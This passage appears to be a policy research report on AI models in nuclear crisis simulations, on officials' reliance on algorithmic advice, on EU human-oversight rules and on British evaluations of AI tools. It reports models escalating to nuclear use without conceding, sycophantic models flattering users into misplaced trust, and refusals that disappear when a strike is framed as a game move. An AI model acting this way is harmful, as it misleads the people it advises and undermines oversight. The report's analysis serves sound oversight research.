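In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games in which each side controlled one of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

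| Share of games in which the model… | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| went as far as threatening an all-out strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. Deadlines also changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly by holding back, but won six of eight when the scenario set a time limit. An official who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

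The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won outright. A side that made a concession lost ground unless its opponent backed down at least as far. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 when GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won at once, though real threats do not transfer territory automatically.

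Payne's simulation also included accidents, giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by up to three steps. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Gemini chose the third deliberately. One critical reply took its title from this result, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

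In League and Dawson's game, by contrast, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute avoided war, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When they also gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They therefore suspect that escalation comes from the goals players are given. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu, so they cannot say which difference between the studies explains the results. They propose running one model a few hundred times to find out.

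Panda and Reddie attribute the models' behavior to their training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but little about backing down, and official statements tend to exaggerate a state's readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model could learn a good deal about coercion from its training data but apply it only when a game gives it something to win.

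Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI ran the largest test. They had eight models recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

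This figure is a rate per answer and Payne's 95 per cent is a rate per game, which explains part of the gap between them. In Payne's games, the two sides together had an average of about 31 chances to act. If each chance carried an independent 2 per cent risk of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and from crises that build over many turns. Policymakers who see a model's rate of nuclear use in a briefing need to know whether it is per answer or per game.

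### What real governments would do

None of these experiments shows that models act as governments would. Even Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people playing a game, and League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action more than reality does.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nuclear-armed states have been through several severe crises. Suppose there have been ten. If governments used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of such crises, ten in a row without nuclear use would be practically impossible. If the risk were 10 per cent per crisis, the chance of ten without nuclear use would be 35 per cent, and if the risk were 1 per cent, it would be 90 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that governments in past crises did not behave like Payne's models, but planners cannot tell from so few crises whether the real risk is 1 per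 cent or 10 per cent. Payne adds that leaders may never yet have faced enough pressure to break the taboo on nuclear use.

### Advice and human decisions

The crisis-game experiments did not test whether a model's advice helps the person who receives it, a question Jensen and colleagues leave to future work. The closest evidence comes from a much simpler task.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

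People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. The experience score mainly measured use of AI and having heard about it, with factual knowledge making up only a fifth. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the knowledge questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about people who understand the technology well.

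In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier sample. On the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials with advice, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18 and 8 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. That adjustment matters because the cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice and the public 52, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public had also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

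Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this is probably not a rate of under-reliance, because the analysis seems to count nearly every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The cadets did five easy rounds each, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, or roughly 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516.

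The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6 per cent otherwise. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible in most situations, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right.

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and call for similar work with mid-career and senior officers. The participants were cadets, who have not yet commanded anyone in a crisis. They could also check the advice against the picture; a minister told that a blockade will not lead to war cannot check that prediction in the same way. The results support at most the narrow claim that military training may reduce over-reliance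 on advice people can check for themselves.

Officers can also err by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### Testing a model when the event almost never happens

Models can be tested on past crises, but their training data probably includes how those crises ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suggest starting from the true history and changing it step by step to find the point at which the model stops repeating what really happened. Testers could also use crises that began after the model's training ended. There would be few of these, and most would end without war, so a model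 that always predicted peace would score well. Testers would have to measure a model's skill against that baseline.

Agreement among runs of one model is weak evidence because every run has the same faults, as with simulated citizens. Agreement among different models is better evidence, but their training data may include the same books on strategy, much as the British epidemic models all shared an assumption about immunity.

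Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A planner who asks once will not see this inconsistency. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of escalation questions, more than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

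Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found that rewording a crisis, or running it again unchanged, altered what models decided. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, fixed the first nine rounds of an escalating crisis and left only the tenth to the model, so any difference had to come from the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine models took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game, so a refusal in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another.

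Some changes to a prompt should change a model's answer. Models in Jensen and colleagues' test chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine. Testers need to decide beforehand which changes should matter. A model can fail by reacting to a change of language. It can also fail by ignoring a change in the players from pacifists to sociopaths, as the models in Lamparth and colleagues' game did.

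Expert reviewers can catch plans that are illegal, impossible or self-contradictory, but they have no experience of nuclear war either. Military officers reviewed some of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios and judged all of them valid, which supports the scenarios but not the models' responses to them. These checks are better at exposing a bad model than at confirming a good one, as was the case when the campus crowd simulation was tested against a calm exit.

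### Ideas and odds

The best argument for using language models in crisis games starts with the weaknesses of current games. Experts are expensive, so organisers run each game only a handful of times and cannot control for the players' habits. According to League and Dawson, models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens. If one of those games produces a move that staff had not considered, planners can judge it on its merits, as Bankes wanted, without trusting the model. Governments that expect to consult AI in a crisis also need to rehearse with it and learn how their staff respond to its advice.

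Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use models for supporting work. A model could draft scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, or search hundreds of pages of debriefing notes for moments when players' reasons did not fit their decisions. Most of this work is easy for a person to check.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no open-ended game that uses language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can examine. One reason is that a model may write both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. For example, if a player moves a patrol closer to a border, a model acting as umpire might describe an exchange of fire. The other players would then respond to a battle that the umpire invented, and the record of the game would show an escalating crisis. Matlin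 would use such games only to stress-test the models themselves.

Matlin also lists a "failure of strategic imagination", which would undermine the main benefit that supporters expect. Payne's results partly support this concern. Both sides made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but a leader who rehearsed against Payne's models would never have met an opponent willing to make one, and might conclude that offering a way out is pointless. League and Dawson's models did find ways out, but a player could not easily tell which kind of opponent she was facing.

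The argument for using language models to widen the range of ideas is convincing where people can judge each idea for themselves, but it does not justify using them to estimate probabilities. If a blockade leads to war in 70 of 100 simulated games, that does not mean a real blockade has a 70 per cent chance of causing one, just as the sea wall did not have an 80 per cent chance of being cheaper.

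## Experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

The crisis-game studies did not settle whether a model's advice improves the decisions of the people who receive it. Researchers have tested this on smaller decisions, such as whether a family qualifies for food aid or where police should wait for a fleeing robber. These decisions are common enough to repeat, and an experimenter can often plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. Most of the officials who took part handle individual cases, and few were ministers or their senior advisers.

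### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the same teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but they did not do so in either the first study (605 people) or the second (904 people).

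The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency was about as strong when the advice came from the human expert as when it came from the algorithm.

The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no automation bias, but they did not show the selective adherence found among members of the public in the second study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory risk algorithm. This is plausible, but they reached the explanation after seeing the result. The effect in the second study may also have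 been partly luck, or civil servants may differ from the public in other ways.

The test for automation bias only measures whether people follow advice from an algorithm more readily than advice from an expert. People who followed both too readily would show no automation bias on this test but would still make many mistakes.

### Advice that fits professional judgement

Police officers have more relevant experience to compare with an algorithm's advice than people judging an imaginary teacher do. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch street-level officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places to wait. Interviews with police had established which place officers would normally choose from experience. For example,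 they would choose the place near the highway after a cash machine robbery, because the robbers usually escape on a highway in a fast car. The AI recommended the expected place to some officers and the other place to the rest, with or without a short reason.

Officers rated advice that matched their professional judgement about 0.4 points more trustworthy, on a scale from 1 to 7, than advice that did not. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice. If an officer had a 50 per cent chance of following the advice, the 0.4-point difference alone would raise that chance to about 52 per cent.

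Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias seems to be less of a risk among front-line officers. Their experiment only partly supports this. Neither location was objectively right, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance. The analysis also left out a group of officers who had received no advice. An officer who followed the AI's advice to go to the highway might have gone there without it.

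It is also reasonable for officers to trust advice more when it agrees with their own judgement, provided that judgement is better than chance. If a tool picks the right one of two locations 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the officer's, its advice is more than 80 per cent likely to be right when the two agree.

| Officer right on her own | Tool right when they agree | Tool right when they disagree |
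|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

All three officers should have less confidence in the tool when it disagrees with them, but only the third should override it. An officer therefore goes wrong if she overestimates her own accuracy or bases her first opinion on something irrelevant. A teacher's ethnicity is irrelevant to how well the teacher will perform, so selective adherence based on it is mistaken as well as unjust.

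### When the right answer is known

Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly if they know the correct answers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, did so with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers advise on the same rules that government officials apply, though they are not officials themselves. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility. A control group of 31 worked alone. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

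| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped the caseworkers on average, but wrong suggestions led them to miss questions they could have answered correctly alone. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. The caseworkers had an average of four years' experience, yet they made the kind of error that human review is supposed to prevent.

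The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a near-perfect chatbot they scored 76 per cent, about 20 points less than they would have scored by copying it. Those who saw only correct suggestions still got 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong, always because they had rejected the correct suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Judging by the table, making it almost perfect would raise the caseworkers' accuracy by only about three points, unless something also helped them to recognise good advice. That estimate is rough because the groups were small. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, which a careful caseworker would normally do.

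Officials may ignore a tool almost completely if nothing obliges them to use it. In 2007, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* reported a trial in Swiss employment offices in which a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers received a statistical system's advice on which programme would suit each jobseeker. These caseworkers kept full discretion and largely disregarded the advice.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for officials in Colorado who decide claims for unemployment benefit. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send them questions. The system suggested topics and drafted questions, which the official could edit. In a randomised trial on past claims, officials rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical records.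 But officials who used it did no better or faster than officials in the trial who worked without it.

The unaided officials must therefore also have done better than the historical standard, perhaps because they had more time than usual and knew that someone would grade their work. An agency that checked only whether staff liked the tool and whether results had improved since last year would have found that both were true and adopted it. The system may still have made officials more consistent with one another, which matters to claimants whose payments depend on which official handles their file.

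Child protection provides the most encouraging results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether workers deciding which reports of abuse to investigate could see an algorithm's output. Access to the output reduced child injuries by 29 per cent and reduced surveillance of Black children. These results came partly from workers becoming better at examining other information in the file that the algorithm had emphasised, so counting how often they agreed with the tool would have missed much of its benefit.

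After one child-abuse hotline introduced a risk score, a glitch made some of the scores wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to study how workers treat a tool's mistakes outside a planned experiment. Call workers' decisions had moved closer to the scores in general, but workers were less likely to follow a score that the glitch had distorted. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a score that did not match them.

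A caseworker can be right to override an algorithm even when its prediction is perfect. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines an algorithm that assigns jobseekers to training according to their predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Suppose one person has an 80 per cent risk, which a course would lower to 78, and another has a 50 per cent risk, which the same course would lower to 30. The algorithm would send the first person. Sending the second would make better use of the place, but an experiment that scored the caseworker against the prediction would record it as under-reliance.

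### Managers and policymakers

Experiments with more senior people have mostly measured their preferences. In a study Burlacu reports in *GenAI*, 813 Italian policymakers chose between hypothetical summaries of research evidence that differed in cost, delivery time and method. They strongly disliked summaries written entirely by AI, even cheap and fast ones. They preferred summaries drafted by AI and reviewed by experts, even over those written by experts alone. *AI adoption in public administration* found that public-sector managers and staff similarly preferred AI in a supporting role.

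The Italian policymakers were also more willing to accept AI if they were told in the description that the model had been validated for this kind of work. Validation is a sensible thing to care about, but such a description is easy to write, and a similar one swayed the West Point cadets even though it was uninformative. Nobody in the Italian study had to act on a summary, so the study cannot show whether policymakers who ask for expert review would notice when the review was careless.

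*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* comes closer to measuring reliance. In a survey experiment on hiring, 538 public managers gave equal weight to advice from AI and from people. They may have given the AI's advice more weight after being reminded that discrimination in hiring is unlawful. That shift would make sense if the AI discriminated less than the people it would replace, but the reminder included no information about that.

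### Explanations

Many designers hope that explaining a tool's recommendations will help officials rely on it more wisely. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations raised officers' trust by an estimated 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. The true effect could be zero, or as large as the effect of a recommendation agreeing with the officer. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* found a clearer effect among citizens, who have less experience to draw on.

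Higher trust is an improvement only if people also make better decisions. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online workers. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose which area to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. The assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both.

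No type of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust. The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the online workers in about three. The assistant was right in four, so the online workers would have done better by always accepting its choice. Officers who received both kinds of explanation reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Each version had an average of three officers, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

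The test was hard for any explanation to pass. Nobody can prove where a patrol should have gone, so Mehrotra and colleagues assigned the correct answers themselves, and participants had only indirect clues about which source to believe. In their comments, half of the officers wrote that they worked out their own answer before looking at the assistant's. Twelve of the online workers admitted that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

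### Confidence, known weaknesses and feedback

An official who cannot assess a tool's reasoning may still be able to use information about how often it fails. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 online workers to judge whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups received predictions from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. One of these groups saw only the predictions. Each of the other three also saw one further piece of information, which was either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

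To calculate the AI's record on similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler program to predict where the AI went wrong. This program might learn, for instance, that the AI does badly on self-employed people over sixty. Participants performed better with any of this information than without it. Those who saw the AI's confidence or its record on similar people also became better at telling when to follow the AI's advice, and the record helped slightly more.

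The signals were far from perfect, as they would be in practice. The AI made eight errors in the 40 scored cases, and in four of them its confidence was misleadingly high, so someone who relied on the signal alone would have missed them. The second program was right only 66 per cent of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent.

Participants in every group learned after each case whether they had been right. So did the people in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, where displaying an AI's confidence also helped. Mehrotra and colleagues didn't tell participants their results until the end, and nothing they displayed made a difference. Feedback is a likely reason for the different findings, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Officials who decide benefit claims may wait months for an appeal to reveal an error, and most errors never lead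 to an appeal.

An agency could supply the missing feedback by training staff on old cases whose answers it knows, including some that the tool gets wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. Staff who start with a run of easy cases that the tool gets right may find it hard to become suspicious of it later.

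### Deciding before seeing the advice

In an experiment with 199 online participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some participants had to decide before the suggestion appeared, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but people liked them least. That is a problem for an agency that chooses its tools based on staff preference.

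Committing to an answer first can make people rely too little on advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Agreeing less often is an improvement if the tool is usually wrong when it conflicts with an expert, but it would probably have led to more errors with the near-perfect chatbot in the food stamp study. Before choosing this remedy, an agency therefore needs to know whether its staff more often accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

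### A language model's manner

Unlike a risk score, a language model adapts its answer to the person asking. Officials already ask general-purpose chatbots policy questions. *GovChat* collected 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions in the United States, and a fifth of them concerned policy analysis. The OECD lists both automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants who use AI in this way. Experiments on how a model's manner affects trust have been done almost entirely on members of the public.

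Developers train chat models partly on what users approve of, which encourages *sycophancy*, or agreeing with the user whatever the facts. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more.

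María Victoria Carro (2024) found the reverse. Participants answered factual questions with the help of either ordinary ChatGPT or a version instructed to be sycophantic. Those given the sycophantic version trusted it less, rating it lower and stopping using it more often. This is probably because they could check its answers and catch it agreeing with something false, whereas nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel. Most policy judgements are also hard to check. A minister who asks whether her housing plan is sound cannot look up the answer, so flattery may raise her trust without being detected.

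Sycophancy also makes a model's agreement less informative. In the earlier example, an officer who was right 70 per cent of the time could be 90 per cent sure when an independent tool agreed with her. Suppose she instead tells a model her opinion first, and it agrees with 95 per cent of her correct opinions and 60 per cent of her wrong ones. She can then be only 79 per cent sure when it agrees. If it always agreed, she would still be at 70 per cent. Officials who want a second opinion should therefore form their own view first but leave it out of what they tell the model. They can also ask again as if they held the opposite view and see whether the answer changes.

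How certain advice sounds also strongly affects whether people follow it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI's help. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. The gain depends on the AI expressing doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, people can't tell which ones to check.

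Fluent explanations can mislead people, as confident wording can. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. Officials are used to treating length as a sign of work because a colleague usually needs an afternoon to write three pages of reasons, but a model can produce them in seconds.

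Warnings may help a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a general warning beforehand gave participants some protection against a model that tried to change their opinions. A model that agrees with everything poses a different danger, however, and people may find it much harder to guard against flattery than against open persuasion.

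### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and many uses in hiring, lending and policing. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

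Most of the forecasts and simulations in earlier sections probably fall outside this duty, and the Act excludes military systems. EU legislators have postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Ben Green (2022), an American scholar of technology policy, argues that duties of this kind wrongly assume people can carry them out. Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what those policies ask. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Green adds that such rules do harm by letting governments adopt flawed tools on the promise that someone will catch the errors. When nobody does, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of the officials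 who bought the tool.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first part of the argument. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, though the professionals' own biases still influenced them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They were not public officials, but they did the kind of work for which the Act requires oversight.

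The overseers may have failed to notice discrimination because it is hard to see in individual cases. Suppose a tool recommends 60 per cent of male applicants and 45 per cent of equally qualified women. Someone who reviews ten of each will see about six men and four or five women recommended, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Each recommendation may look reasonable on its own, and the discrimination shows only in a count over hundreds of cases. No individual reviewer makes that count, but an agency could do it every month.

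The hotline workers had a different task, in which they could see facts about a particular family that conflicted with a distorted risk score. Their record is good evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, and it is one reason to keep the duty of human oversight. Another is that removing the duty might leave no overseer. Someone with the power to stop a system can limit the damage from obvious failures, even if she misses subtler errors, and a claimant who wants to challenge a decision needs a person to talk to.

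Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and then show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, with the public able to review both. Green would not simply remove people from these decisions. The proposal is compatible with Article 14 and would make it much stronger. Under the article's current text, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak substitute for catching errors. The civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third study may have avoided selective adherence because a scandal had made them aware of discrimination, but a national scandal is a far more powerful reminder than a training slide. Kahn and colleagues argue from the cadets' results that education can reduce automation bias. However, their experiment did not assign anyone to training, so it cannot separate the effect of the academy's teaching from the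 effect of whom it admits.

Overseers also need to be free to disagree with the tool. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes research by two German business schools which found that workers face penalties for rejecting an AI's recommendation even when they know better. The research did not concern government, but an official with a backlog of claims has similar reasons to accept a tool's recommendations. She can blame the tool if she approves a wrong answer, but she is solely responsible if she overrides a correct one.

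An agency that must comply by December 2027 can use the food stamp study's inexpensive method to test beforehand whether its overseers catch errors. It would take past cases whose correct answers experts have confirmed, plant errors in some of the tool's recommendations, and have its future overseers review them at their normal pace. It would then count how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they reverse. To detect discrimination, it would have to compare outcomes between groups across the whole set, because the staff could find nothing wrong in any single case and still miss it.

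## British departments testing AI tools for policy work

The British government's rules for checking its own models grew out of a failed 2012 competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Officials at the Department for Transport used a tool called the GDP Resilience Model to help work out how large a loan facility each bidder would need in case the franchise ran short of money. According to *Lessons for the private sector*, by the accountancy body ICAEW, flaws in the process produced loan figures substantially below what the department's target for defaults required, and nobody had checked the model well enough for something so important. The competition collapsed after a legal challenge.

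That October the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments checked their models. His *Review of quality assurance* (2013) led to the AQuA Book, a handbook on analytical quality assurance that the government published in 2015 and revised in 2025.

### Who checks a model

The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), divides responsibility among four roles. The *commissioner*, the official who wants the answer, explains the problem, agrees the plan and, if possible, tells the analyst how much uncertainty would change the decision. Afterwards, the commissioner should use the results only for the agreed purpose and within their stated limits. The *analyst* designs and carries out the work, tests it, and records its assumptions and limits. The *assurer* reviews the analyst's tests, adds more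 where necessary and reports any errors. The *approver*, usually someone senior, examines the analyst's and assurer's work and signs it off.

One person may fill several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. The amount of checking depends on how much harm an error could do, how complex the work is and how new the method is. The handbook uses "validation" more broadly than earlier sections of this report, to mean checking that an analysis suits its purpose. An assurer should therefore also catch the third error on Balci's list, solving the wrong problem.

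These rules give an official who cannot judge a model herself a reason to trust it, because someone independent has checked it. In Lee and See's terms, her trust is based on process. But good process does not guarantee an accurate forecast. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) reports that NHS Test and Trace, the COVID-19 testing service, underestimated demand for tests in September 2020 and then had to limit the number available to the public.

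The 2025 edition treats most AI as a "black box", whose workings nobody can easily see or explain. Departments should therefore put more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts' checks of the output. Analysts should consider how to compare a generative model's answers with known correct ones, and how to detect whether its performance declines as new data become less like the old. Departments may depart from most of this guidance if they explain why, but the rule about a separate assurer is mandatory for all analysis, with or without AI.

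That rule is awkward to apply when an official uses an AI tool directly. She does the analyst's work by choosing the question, the settings and the documents, so a second person should check the result. But she may think of the tool as the analyst and herself as the assurer. If she used the tool because she was short of time, she also may not look for someone else to check the result.

### Consult

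The government runs about 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone may comment on a proposal, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a technology team inside government, built Consult to sort the written answers into themes. The program proposes a list of themes for each question, and the policy team edits the list. A language model then assigns one or more themes from the list to each answer. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up, and they can also read the original answers.

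The largest published test is *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025), which covers a 17-question consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on reforming disability benefits and employment support. In the test, 125 people reviewed the themes Consult assigned to 87,738 answers. Two people separately reviewed each answer in the first phase, and one person did in the second.

i.AI measured agreement with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing themes and wrongly added ones. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, and a reviewer chooses A, B and C. Everything Consult assigned was right, but it found only two of the three themes, which gives a score of 0.8.

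| Comparison | Answers | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
| Consult with one reviewer, after the consultation closed | 3,400 | 73% | 0.849 |

i.AI concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the reviewers did not sort the answers from scratch. They saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks if they disagreed, so a reviewer who did nothing agreed with Consult perfectly.

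This biases the comparison in Consult's favour. If two careless reviewers each changed 27 per cent of the answers at random and never made the same change, each would match Consult on 73 per cent of answers, but they would match each other on only about 53 per cent (0.73 × 0.73). Consult would score much higher even though the reviewers' changes were worthless.

The two main figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between, which makes the figures hard to compare. The problem is clearest in a separate set of campaign responses. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. i.AI took this as a sign that Consult matches people and may surpass them, but it had not remeasured how well people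 agreed with each other. Better themes may have made the task easier for everyone, or the second group of reviewers may have accepted more of the tool's output. The low first-phase scores at least show that reviewers were willing to overrule the tool.

An earlier evaluation, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026), tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult had an F1 score of 0.76 and ranked the themes in almost the same order as the reviewers did. Only one person reviewed each answer, so the score can't be compared with how often reviewers agree with each other. A fairer test would have some reviewers sort the answers without seeing Consult's choices.

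### Accuracy when people disagree

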